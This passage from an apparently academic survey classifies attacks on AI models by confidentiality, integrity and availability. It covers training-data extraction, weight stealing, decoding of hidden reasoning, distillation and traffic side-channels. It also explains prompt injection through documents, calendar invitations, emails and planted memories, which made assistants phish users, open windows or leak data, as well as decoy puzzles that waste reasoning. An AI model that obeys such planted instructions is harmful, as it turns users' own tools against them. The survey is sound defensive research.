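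With $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages of ChatGPT's training data, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found memorised details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in 16.9% of them. The automatic check missed many memorised passages. Of 494 outputs, the researchers found 150 by searching the web by hand, but only 70 were in the reference set. They estimated that a bigger budget might yield about a gigabyte of text, assuming that ChatGPT memorises text much as a far smaller open model does.

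Nasr and colleagues could confirm an extracted passage only if it was already on the public web, so every confirmed extraction was of published text. A person whose email signature appears in an answer has reason to be upset, but nobody had restricted access to the page it came from. The clearest loss of confidentiality was OpenAI's, because the passages disclosed part of its training data. The result is more worrying for models trained on private records, which could leak in the same way. An attacker would not need a reference set to identify the real text, because the researchers found that a statistical test on the output alone separated memorised passages from invented ones quite precisely.

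The researchers discovered the flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing. Of the production models they tried, the attack worked only on gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced. Blocking requests for endless repetition is easy, but the memorised text would remain in the weights, where another unusual prompt could extract it.

### The last layer of a model

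Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered some of the model's weights. Their attack relies on a property of the last step of the computation and works regardless of what the prompts say.

By the time a model is ready to choose its next token, it has reduced the whole context to a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state. The length *h*, the hidden width, is a rough guide to the size of the model, and vendors often keep it secret. The last layer multiplies the hidden state **g** by a matrix **W**, which has one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the *h* numbers:

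**z** = **W** **g**

The result **z** contains one score, or logit, per token, and another formula turns these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for instance, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

Each output **z** is therefore a weighted sum of the same *h* columns of **W**, so the outputs for all prompts lie in the *h*-dimensional subspace that those columns span. For example, in a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two, every output is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. Someone who collected a few outputs could infer from the plane that the width was two.

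With a real model, the attacker sends random prompts and collects the outputs as the columns of a matrix **Q**. Since **Q** = **W** **H**, where the columns of **H** are the hidden states, the rank of **Q** (its number of linearly independent columns) grows with each new prompt until it reaches *h*. Rounding errors obscure this limit, so the attacker computes the singular values of **Q**, which measure how far the outputs spread in each independent direction, and counts those that come before a sudden drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this method gave an estimate of 2,047.

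The same calculation yields **W** multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix **G**. The outputs alone cannot determine **G**, because **W** **g** equals (**W** **G**)(**G**⁻¹ **g**), so a model with both parts transformed would give identical outputs. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a way to narrow **G** down to a rotation or reflection. Many models scale their hidden states to lie on a sphere, so their outputs lie on an ellipsoid, and fitting its shape provides the extra constraint on **G**.

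OpenAI's interface showed customers the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but it let them add a bias to any token. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct every token's score by using the bias to push unlikely tokens into the visible group and then subtracting it.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
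| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence suggested in the paper is to stop customers from setting a bias and viewing probabilities in the same request, because the attack costs about ten times as much without that combination.

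The practical harm was small. The researchers recovered one layer, saw no obvious way to reach the next, and knew of no immediate use for what they had. OpenAI had given permission in advance, so strictly speaking there was no unauthorized disclosure. But the experiment shows that a customer can piece together secret information from answers that are each permitted.

### Hidden reasoning

Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Vendors hide this text because it may contain sensitive material and because a competitor could train on it. Their APIs send it to the customer in encrypted form. The customer's software returns the encrypted block with the next request, so the vendor does not have to store it.

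The cryptographer Matthew Green tested this arrangement in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Any change to a block produced an error, so the encryption itself held. But an unaltered block worked in a different conversation, and even in a different customer's account. Green reported this in May 2026 and says the vendors did not accept that it had security implications.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that most blocks containing a model's hidden reasoning also worked with other models from the same vendor. The researchers took a block from a strong model that would refuse to reveal its reasoning and got a cheaper model with weaker training, from the same vendor, to copy out the contents. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, and similar pairings worked for OpenAI and Google. Among the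 Claude models tested, only Fable 5 produced blocks that the others could not read. Decoding 10,000 traces through Haiku would have cost about $720.

The researchers had no originals to compare with, so they could not prove that each transcript was exact. On 120 programming problems, though, the transcript's length was usually close to the number of reasoning tokens the vendor billed.

Decoding encrypted reasoning can expose users' secrets as well as the vendor's. Programmers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such logs and decoded 315,320 blocks. They recovered 62 API keys (codes that give a program access to an account), 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses from real users' sessions. Some of the private details they found appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. One common cause was a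 request to clean up a log before sharing it, which led the model to list in its reasoning the secrets it was about to remove. The users could not have checked for this, because the reasoning was encrypted to hide it from competitors and they could not read it either.

The flaw exposed secrets belonging to both the vendors and their users, so a fix designed only to stop competitors might have left users unprotected. Tying each block to the account that created it would protect users who publish their logs, but a competitor could still decode blocks that its own account created. After the researchers reported their findings to the vendors, the same attacks stopped working.

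Within months, *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) disclosed another route. The technique is named after compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that work on it can continue. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the technique yielded raw reasoning from OpenAI's frontier models.

### Copying a model through its answers

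A competitor may not need the hidden reasoning, because it can use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is an accepted practice when vendors use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

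Most of the prompts were harmless individually. According to Anthropic, they stood out because coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to explain, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

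If this account is right, it describes exploitation in the wild, unlike the researchers' demonstrations. The evidence is mostly Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind it. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the report to argue for export controls on chips. Panfilov and colleagues offer limited outside support. When they began the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a few words decoded from Claude, its visible answers shifted towards Claude's style. They call this result exploratory, and it does not establish how Moonshot trained the model.

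Hiding a model's reasoning gives limited protection. Zhang (*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, 2026) trained a model to invent plausible reasoning from the questions put to a target model and the target's answers and summaries. Other models learned more from this invented reasoning than from the answers and summaries alone. In one test that Panfilov and colleagues cite, invented reasoning raised a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 68.4% to 76.0%, although none of OpenAI's hidden reasoning had leaked.

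Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusation in a long argument over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The fraudulent accounts make the case look easier than it is. A customer could use a real name, pay the bill, live in a country where the service is sold, and still train a rival model on the answers in breach of contract. It is unclear whether that customer would also have breached confidentiality.

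Two decent arguments support calling it a breach of confidentiality. First, Saltzer and Schroeder counted the unauthorised use of a proprietary program as a kind of release, and the vendor plainly has not authorised this use. Second, the last-layer attack shows that permitted answers can together reveal a secret.

The attack that extracted a matrix from OpenAI's model gave the customer something the vendor had withheld, which OpenAI could check against its own copy. An honest customer who distils a model gets new weights that behave like the original ones, but obtains nothing the vendor withheld. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) names a model's "hidden reasoning behavior" as the asset to protect. Treating behaviour as a secret makes sense for hidden reasoning, but for ordinary answers it would mean that the vendor discloses its secret to every customer, since the behaviour is what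 it sells.

An honest, paying customer who distills a model breaks only the contract. The service still works, its answers are accurate, and everyone who received them was entitled to them. If this counts as an attack, then not every attack breaks confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The campaigns that Anthropic reported are different because the companies were not entitled to any answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the accounts were obtained by deception. In a limited sense, information reached people who were not authorized to have it, although millions of others could buy the same answers. Anthropic's countermeasures fit this reading. It tightened identity checks, built tools to spot coordinated accounts and shared indicators with other companies. It also worked on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. *Why Hiding Chain-of-Thought Alone Doesn’t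 Stop Distillation Attacks* (Smirnov, 2026) reports that by September the US government had coordinated federal agencies on the problem.

### Encrypted traffic

TLS, the standard encryption for the web, prevents an eavesdropper on a café's wireless network or at an internet provider from reading a conversation with ChatGPT, but it does not hide the length of each message. Assistants send their answers a piece at a time so that users can start reading at once. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed that when each message adds one token, the message's size reveals the number of characters in that token.

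Many sentences can fit the same list of word lengths. Even "She has a ... and a ...", with a four-letter and a five-letter noun missing, has at least 795,600 completions. The researchers therefore trained language models to reconstruct text from the lengths, using ChatGPT's answers as examples. Assistants' wording is predictable, especially in their opening sentences, and the attacking model used each reconstructed sentence to help predict the next.

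On 10,000 test answers from GPT-4, the attack recovered the topic of the opening sentence in about 55% of cases and came very close to its wording in 29%. For whole answers, the success rate was 38%. These figures depend on a generous definition of success. One reconstruction counted even though it said certain foods can help with weight loss and inflammation, where the real sentence said mental focus and productivity. On captured network traffic without delays, the attack succeeded on 38% of opening sentences from ChatGPT in the browser and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot. Anthropic's Claude had the same weakness, but Google's Bard did not.

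After hearing from the researchers, the infrastructure company Cloudflare patched its own AI services by adding text of random length to each message. But more than a year later, *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study of 28 models, found that message sizes alone still revealed a great deal about conversations with several OpenAI models.

Unlike the earlier attack, Whisper Leak tries only to detect whether a user has asked about one chosen topic, which would be enough for a government looking for dissidents. It trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of messages in traffic from 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering and 11,716 unrelated questions. On a measure where 100% means perfect separation of the two groups, the attack scored above 98% against many models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It scored 91% against Claude 3 Haiku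 and between 82% and 84% against the Gemini models. Anthropic and Google send several tokens at a time, probably for reasons unrelated to security, and this blurs the pattern of sizes and timing.

McDonald and Bar Or's most alarming projection assumes an eavesdropper who watches 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the chosen topic. They projected that, for 17 of the 28 models, a classifier could catch up to a fifth of the target conversations without a single false alarm. This is much less certain than it sounds, because the test was too small to show much about how often false alarms would occur in mass surveillance. For Claude 3 Haiku, the projected share of correct alarms was 100% if the classifier had to catch 5% of the targets, but 2.3% if it had to catch 10%. One false alarm among roughly 2,300 test questions would produce a drop that steep. At that rate, the eavesdropper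 would get about four false alarms in 10,000 conversations, against a one-in-ten chance of catching the real target. Microsoft (2025) acknowledges that the volume and variety of its data limit the projections.

Eavesdropping on traffic is the clearest example of an attack that breaks confidentiality alone. The eavesdropper only listens, so every answer arrives unaltered and on time. The attack does not use the model, so training the model to resist malicious instructions would not help.

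Disguising the traffic helps, but it slows responses or uses more bandwidth. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each message. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, it lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk. Microsoft could be right despite the small drop, because a few extra false alarms are enough to ruin a search for one conversation in 10,000. Some other providers declined to change anything, and several never replied.

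## Integrity of answers, memory and actions

Rehberger applies the legal definition of integrity, which concerns improper modification, to attacks on assistants. The definition suits a bank record, which had a correct value before someone changed it. It is hard to say what an attacker has improperly changed in an assistant's answer, because the answer has no earlier version. Two requests for the same summary will usually produce different but acceptable texts, and the model sometimes invents a fact with no attacker involved.

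*A CIA Triad-Based Taxonomy of Prompt Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) defines integrity as the trustworthiness and accuracy of a model's output. Under that definition, every mistake a model makes counts as a loss of integrity, even if nobody attacked it. An attack can also leave an answer accurate. For example, if an accounting firm plants an instruction that makes an assistant recommend it, and the firm is good, every sentence of the recommendation may be true.

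### A counterfactual test

By a more useful test, an attack breaks integrity when someone without authority makes an answer or action differ from what the user's request and the genuine material would have produced. The material is whatever emails, pages or files the assistant reads for the task. The test assumes that the assistant does not follow any instructions in them.

Because a model's answers vary by chance, the test has to compare the usual range of answers, not two particular texts. Suppose an assistant gets a date wrong in one summary out of fifty through ordinary error, and a hidden sentence in the document raises the rate to forty out of fifty. Whoever wrote the sentence is responsible for most of the wrong dates, although nobody could say which ones.

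The test also distinguishes an attack on the assistant from a faithful summary of a false document. Suppose a thief posing as a supplier writes to the office worker and openly claims to have new bank details. An assistant that reports "the supplier says its bank details have changed" has summarized the letter correctly. If hidden text instead orders the assistant to announce the change as its own finding, and the assistant obeys, the thief has altered the answer. The assistant has failed only in the second case, though the worker may pay the thief in either.

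In practice nobody has the alternative answer to compare with. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) proposes a defence called A/B testing that comes close to producing one. The software runs the session with the outside data, simulates it again without that data, and asks the user to confirm if the outcomes differ. This should work well for actions, since calendar data, for example, should not affect whether a window opens. It works badly for summaries of outside data, because the two sessions will always differ. Checking the integrity of an answer therefore requires a judgement about what a faithful answer would have said.

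### Answers

Google added generative AI to Google Docs in 2023 to summarise or rephrase users' documents. Rehberger showed that instructions in a document could make the assistant instead produce a scam message urging the user to call a phone number. An accurate summary might have mentioned a strange passage about a phone number, but would not have presented it as the assistant's own advice. Rehberger reported the problem on June 22, 2023, and Google had not resolved it when the paper came out eighteen months later.

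In a later version, planted text made Gemini in Google Drive show the victim a link to a Google Meet video call with the scammer. Because the link led to a genuine Google service, a filter that looked for suspicious addresses would probably not have removed it.

Scammers already send such messages by email, but Nassi and colleagues argue that people trust Google's assistant more than an email or a text message, and may therefore enter a password on a page that the assistant recommends. They did not test this on users, but it seems plausible, particularly because the user asked for the answer and has no sender's address to be suspicious of.

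Some planted instructions take effect only for a chosen reader. Microsoft 365 Copilot has access to the user's name, job title and manager, and Rehberger used this to write emails whose instructions applied only if a particular person was reading. The rest of the company would get a correct summary. Rehberger imagines a phishing message that appears only when the chief executive opens the email. The counterfactual test therefore has to use the victim's own account, because an investigator who opens the same email with the same assistant from another account will get a correct answer and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

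Attackers can also hide the instructions from everyone by writing them in invisible Unicode characters. Goodside discovered that models can read these characters, which later hid data in the 2024 Copilot link attack. The characters only conceal text, so the counterfactual test cannot classify them on their own. The label depends on what the hidden instructions were, and it applies only if the model obeys them, because otherwise nothing has changed.

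The same is true of the control codes in Rehberger's last integrity scenario. Models can output codes that a command-line terminal executes instead of displaying, so an injection can disrupt the user's terminal, put text on the clipboard or leak data. Ordinary software prevents this by printing the codes as visible characters, regardless of the attacker's goal.

### Memory

A false entry in persistent memory can affect every later conversation, whereas a scam message in a document affects one answer. Saltzer and Schroeder's old definition of integrity also fits an assistant best in the case of memory, because memories are stored information and a stranger who adds one has made an unauthorised modification, even before any answer changes.

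Microsoft (2026) found companies planting instructions in assistants' memory to promote themselves. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The button's link contains the prompt, as the malicious link did in SearchLeak. On some sites, the prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The most aggressive examples put a whole paragraph of marketing copy into memory.

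Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made package called CiteMET. Promoters described such tools as a "growth hack" for getting assistants to cite a website. The links can target ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and other assistants because most assistants accept a prompt in a web address.

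This is exploitation in the wild, because businesses tried to alter the memories of real customers' assistants. How often they succeeded is much less clear. Microsoft gives no success rate and says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The report's examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions with a company that a poisoned assistant recommended, are all invented.

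By the counterfactual test, a successful prompt breaks integrity even though the user clicked the button, because the button offered a summary, and a request for a summary would not have added an entry to memory. The user could have read the full prompt by hovering over the link or looking at the assistant's input box, so one could argue that they gave permission. That argument would be stronger if the assistant displayed the prompt and waited for the user to send it.

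Memory can also give text more authority. In the ranking by Damianakis and Psounis, memories that the assistant extracts automatically have no more authority than a web page, while a user's custom settings rank with the user's messages. According to Microsoft, however, an assistant treats a planted memory as a genuine preference of the user. A company's claims about itself then carry more weight in later conversations than they did on its website. Microsoft adds that many of these sites have comment sections, so an assistant that treats a site as trustworthy may also rely too much on strangers' comments there.

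A planted entry may stay in memory for months without affecting anything if the user never asks about event planning or cryptocurrency. When it does affect an answer, the user has little chance of noticing, because a recommendation looks the same whether or not a planted entry influenced it. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, and Microsoft recommends doing so regularly.

Researchers had already planted memories in ChatGPT and Gemini. Rehberger notes that OpenAI chose not to require the user's confirmation before ChatGPT saved a memory, which also made continuing data theft possible. Nassi and colleagues suggest barring Gemini from saving anything after it has read outside data. That rule would prevent instructions in a document from planting memories. It would stop the summary buttons only if the assistant read the web page before saving the memory, because the button's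 instruction arrives as if the user had typed it.

### Actions

Nassi and colleagues also demonstrated the widest range of unauthorised actions. They attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, mostly by sending the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. They needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted invitations from the sender. The attack began when the victim asked about upcoming events and Gemini read the titles.

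Google had designed Gemini to contain this kind of problem. A central model, the orchestrator, plans each task and passes the parts to specialised agents for services such as the calendar, email and smart-home devices. One agent cannot start another, and agents do not share their working context. But every agent returns its output to the orchestrator, and the calendar agent's output included the malicious title. The title contained an instruction to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then use a different agent. The delay got around the separation between agents, and the harmful action followed a remark that requested no action.

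In one test, the user thanked Gemini for reading out the day's events, and Gemini opened the windows of the flat. This is clearly a loss of integrity by the counterfactual test, because a user's thanks and a list of meetings give Gemini no reason to open a window. The legal definition would not cover it, because a window is not information. The deletion of calendar events fits the older definitions better, because someone without permission removed stored data.

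The researchers borrowed a risk assessment method from car security. They rated each scenario's impact by its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy, and combined that with a likelihood score. They then rated the scenarios again, assuming the assistant had five defences they recommend, such as A/B testing and a limit on how many tools can run in a row.

| Scenario | Evidence | Risk | Risk with the five defences |
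|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive message read aloud | Tested | High | Low |
| Unwanted investment advice | Tested | Medium | Very low |
| Phishing | Argued from the investment test | Very high | Medium |
| Disinformation through memory | Earlier demonstration by someone else | Low | Very low |
| Adding or deleting calendar events | Tested | Medium | Very low |
| Opening windows | Tested | Critical | Medium |
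| Turning on a boiler | Tested | High | Low |
| Switching lights | Tested | High | Low |
| Downloading a file | Tested | Medium | Very low |
| Locating the user | Tested | High | Low |
| Streaming video of the user | Tested | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details | Tested | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing emails | Tested | Critical | Medium |
| A worm spreading by email | Argued from the email theft | Critical | Medium |

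Nassi and colleagues write that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but in their own list the figure is ten out of fourteen, or 71%. They also describe all fourteen as demonstrated, but their account of the experiments covers only eleven. They reasoned that a link to an investment page could instead lead to a phishing site, and that an attacker could use stolen contacts to spread the attack as a worm. The first inference is sound, but a worm would be harder to achieve because each copy would have to get past the next person's settings and filters.

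The ratings understate the harm of false answers. Disinformation is rated lowest, below a deleted meeting, because the researchers treated it as something that might affect the user's mood and rated its financial impact negligible. But a false statement about a supplier's bank details could cost a company far more than $10,000, a loss their scale counts as critical. They rated the open window critical only because someone might photograph the user through it, and rated the danger of burglary one step lower.

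The improvement in the last column depends on a close calculation. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. As the researchers describe a typical calendar attack, it scores 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the target, 3 for preparation time and 2 for what the victim has to do:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

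Anything from 2.4 upwards is "very likely". With the defences, they estimate that an attacker would need specialists, powerful computers, inside knowledge and months of work:

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

This counts as "unlikely", but only just, since the next category starts at 1.2. One more point on any factor would move all six medium risks in the last column back to high, for example if an attacker could prepare in under a month instead of under a year. The researchers estimated these scores without attacking a version of Gemini that had the defences.

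The researchers reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injections. These measures overlap only partly with the researchers' five defences. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks ran on its live products. They were proofs of concept, and the researchers used only their own accounts and homes. Gavish (2026), writing for the company's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection requires ongoing work.

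Under the counterfactual test, all fourteen scenarios break integrity because an attacker decides what Gemini says, remembers or does. Several, such as the video stream and the thefts, also break confidentiality.

### Injected text on the open web

Researchers sent the calendar invitations, but other people plant instructions on ordinary web pages. Damianakis and Psounis cite two measurements, a web scan and a rise reported by Google. Both are real findings, but the original publications show that neither counts successful attacks.

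*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) scanned about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. It found 27,860 matches in 1.2 billion addresses. More than half were harmless, often because the page was an article or tutorial about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were on 9,676 pages, which belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. A single website that adds the same line to every page can account for hundreds of injections.

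In about 81% of cases, the site's own operator had planted the text. Most of the rest was in material that others had supplied, such as job advertisements, and under 2% was in comments and similar posts. The typical injection is therefore something a website owner says to visiting machines, and often the owner wants to be left alone. To study motives, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. An injection could have more than one purpose:

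- 8,894 tried to disrupt the machine reading the page, nearly all by making it produce garbage such as random numbers.
- 4,093 tried to protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse.
- 3,096 tried to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in a form.
- 1,521 tried to improve someone's reputation, through product promotion, forced citations or favourable reviews.
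- 13 tried to steal secrets or a system prompt.

The 1,521 attempts at promotion, about a tenth of the total, most resemble Microsoft's planted recommendations. The protective injections are harder to judge. A publisher has some say over the use of its own text, so an assistant that declines to copy an article at the publisher's request has not necessarily lost integrity. But that authority does not extend to the rest of the user's answer. If a page makes the assistant recite random numbers instead of summarizing, someone with no authority over the assistant has deprived the user of a summary, even if the publisher had good reason to object to the visit.

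Most of the injections would also be unlikely to reach a model. About half of the 15,387 were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page. An assistant that extracts only the page's text never passes these headers to its model. Of all the injections, 87% were invisible to human visitors. This shows that they were meant for machines, but not whether any machine followed them.

Khodayari and colleagues separately tested whether models obey the injections. They presented 100 of the injected pages in four formats to 13 models and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of these 5,200 runs (about 1.6%). When they received plain text, which no longer shows that a sentence was hidden, they obeyed in 3.9% of runs, and the smallest models in 8%. With the raw server response, the rate was 0.2%, but this understates how readily the models obey, because about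 a quarter of those runs failed, mostly when the input was too long for the model. In six cases, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway.

Two closed-source models obeyed in 5 of 800 runs. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers tested the models without the products around them, on one task, using mostly low-effort text. Commercial assistants have extra filters, which should lower the rate, but their memories and tools make each failure more harmful. The count of 12,075 is a minimum, because the search would have missed instructions in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, as well as pages that show their instructions only to AI visitors.

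Three Google researchers, Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande, reported in an April 2026 post that malicious prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They searched several editions of the archive for typical injection phrases, had Gemini sort the matches, and checked the results by hand. The post does not give the counts behind the percentage, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

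Google's "malicious" category also excludes most of what matters for the integrity of answers. It covers attempts to steal data or destroy files, while attempts to make assistants promote a business are in a separate group, so the 32% rise does not appear to include planted recommendations. Within the malicious group, the researchers mostly found simple experiments and pranks by individual website owners. They saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, but they expect attackers to become more ambitious as assistants become more capable.

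## Availability of the service and of single answers

Khodayari and colleagues found that some website owners plant instructions in their pages to disrupt the machines that read them. When this works, the user loses one answer, but the assistant will handle the next page normally. An attacker can also stop an assistant from answering anything one user asks, or take the service down for everyone.

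All of these are losses of availability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* focuses on the larger losses. Its examples are floods of prompts, very long inputs, expensive tool loops and "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the operator's bill. A vendor can limit all four by rationing computation. Rationing does not prevent a refused summary, because refusing takes less computation than summarizing.

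### The whole service

ChatGPT began to fail on November 7, 2023, according to The Stack, and the trouble got worse the next day. OpenAI's public incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), starts at noon Pacific time on November 8. OpenAI announced a fix within 40 minutes, but the outages continued into the evening. Almost eight hours after its first notice, OpenAI attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". In a DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack, many machines together send a service more traffic than it can handle. About 25 hours after the first notice, OpenAI declared the incident over. The outages affected both ChatGPT and the API, through which other companies' programs use the models.

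OpenAI has confirmed little else, though it told CNN that the outages had compromised no user information, according to Kelly's *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack*. The log contains no attacker's name and no indication of whether the traffic consisted of prompts or ordinary web requests. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, as it had for a multi-day outage of Microsoft's cloud services that June. In October 2024, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of two brothers for running the group. They accused the pair of 35,000 attacks in one year and listed ChatGPT and Microsoft among the targets, according to CBS News' *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang*.

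If the prosecutors are right, this was exploitation in the wild and affected only availability. It had little to do with language models, since the same list of targets includes airports and a hospital.

A DDoS attack can be hard to distinguish from a surge in legitimate use. OpenAI had just announced new products, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, at first suggested that unexpectedly high interest in them had caused the outages. The Stack adds that OpenAI's engineers had made the opposite mistake when ChatGPT launched, taking real customers for a DDoS attack.

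DDoS protection can also take a service down. In September 2025, badly configured DDoS rules blocked some of the files that ChatGPT's web page needs to display answers. OpenAI estimates that up to 20% of page loads failed to show a response during the incident, which occurred intermittently over about three hours. The model had generated the answers, but users saw a blank space. OpenAI mentions no attacker, so this was a fault rather than an attack. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI switched off automatic blocking for the servers that hold those files.

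### One user or one document

An attack can also make ChatGPT useless to one person while it works for everyone else. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes how Rehberger did this in 2024. Instructions in a document made ChatGPT save a false memory that the user preferred every question to be answered with a notice that ChatGPT was under maintenance. ChatGPT then gave that answer to every question, even in new conversations, until the user deleted the memory.

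Deleting the memory is easy, but the user first has to suspect it. ChatGPT displays a short notice when it saves a memory, but someone who misses the notice will probably believe the maintenance message and wait. OpenAI's monitoring might not help either, because its servers would still answer every request promptly.

OpenAI called planted memories a "model safety issue", not a security issue. Rehberger disagreed, and this attack supports his view. A stranger with no access to the account stopped its owner from using the service, and the effect persisted.

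Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?* describes a smaller case, the refused email in Rehberger's catalogue. Rehberger sent himself and two other people the same biography of Albert Einstein, with different instructions for each named recipient, and all three opened it with the live Copilot in Edge or Teams. Copilot gave Rehberger a greeting from an invented character, told the second recipient that the message was not for them and that access was denied, and gave the third a summary that replaced Einstein's university in Zurich with the University of Washington. Microsoft replied that the problem did not require immediate servicing.

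The second recipient could still open the email, so they lost only the summary. The loss would be greater if an agent were processing a shared mailbox unattended, because nobody would open the refused message by hand. The notice was also false, so the reply also fails the counterfactual test for integrity.

### Loops and wasted reasoning

An assistant that uses tools can get stuck in a loop if a tool returns text telling it to call the same tool again. Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi23, tried this on ChatGPT in 2023 and reported in *LLM Apps* that it entered the loop but, in several attempts, stopped after about ten calls. A user could have pressed the stop button sooner, and OpenAI would have paid for the wasted work, since subscribers pay a fixed price. Rehberger thought the danger was greater for automated services that read untrusted text with nobody watching.

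A limit on calls does not limit how long a model reasons between them. Kumar, Roh and colleagues planted decoy problems in the material that a model reads (*OverThink*, 2025, since extended to newer models). Each decoy is a harmless puzzle with a reason why the model must solve it before answering the user. The model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual.

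Problems that are hard for people do not always make the best decoys. Three reasoning models spent an average of 8,923 tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but 21,080 on a simple Sudoku. Kumar and colleagues think a puzzle with many small steps, each easy to check, keeps a model checking its work and backtracking. Most of their tests used similar problems, in which the model calculates the long-run value of moving between states that carry rewards.

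| Model or agent | Task | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | Questions on short passages | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Questions on web articles | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Questions on web articles | 450 | 5,820 | 13× |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Questions on web articles | 560 | 3,610 | 6× |
| Claude 3.7 (Anthropic) | Questions on web articles | 340 | 1,710 | 5× |
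| Codex with GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Programming | 186 | 795 | 4.3× |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Programming | 225 | 622 | 2.8× |

The decoy made o1 use about 7,000 extra tokens on both kinds of question. The increase was 46-fold for short passages only because o1 normally needs so little reasoning for them. Accuracy changed little, with GPT-5's falling from 84% to 80% on the web articles and o1's rising from 91% to 95%. When the researchers optimised a decoy and fitted it to the article, GPT-5's reasoning rose to about 15,500 tokens.

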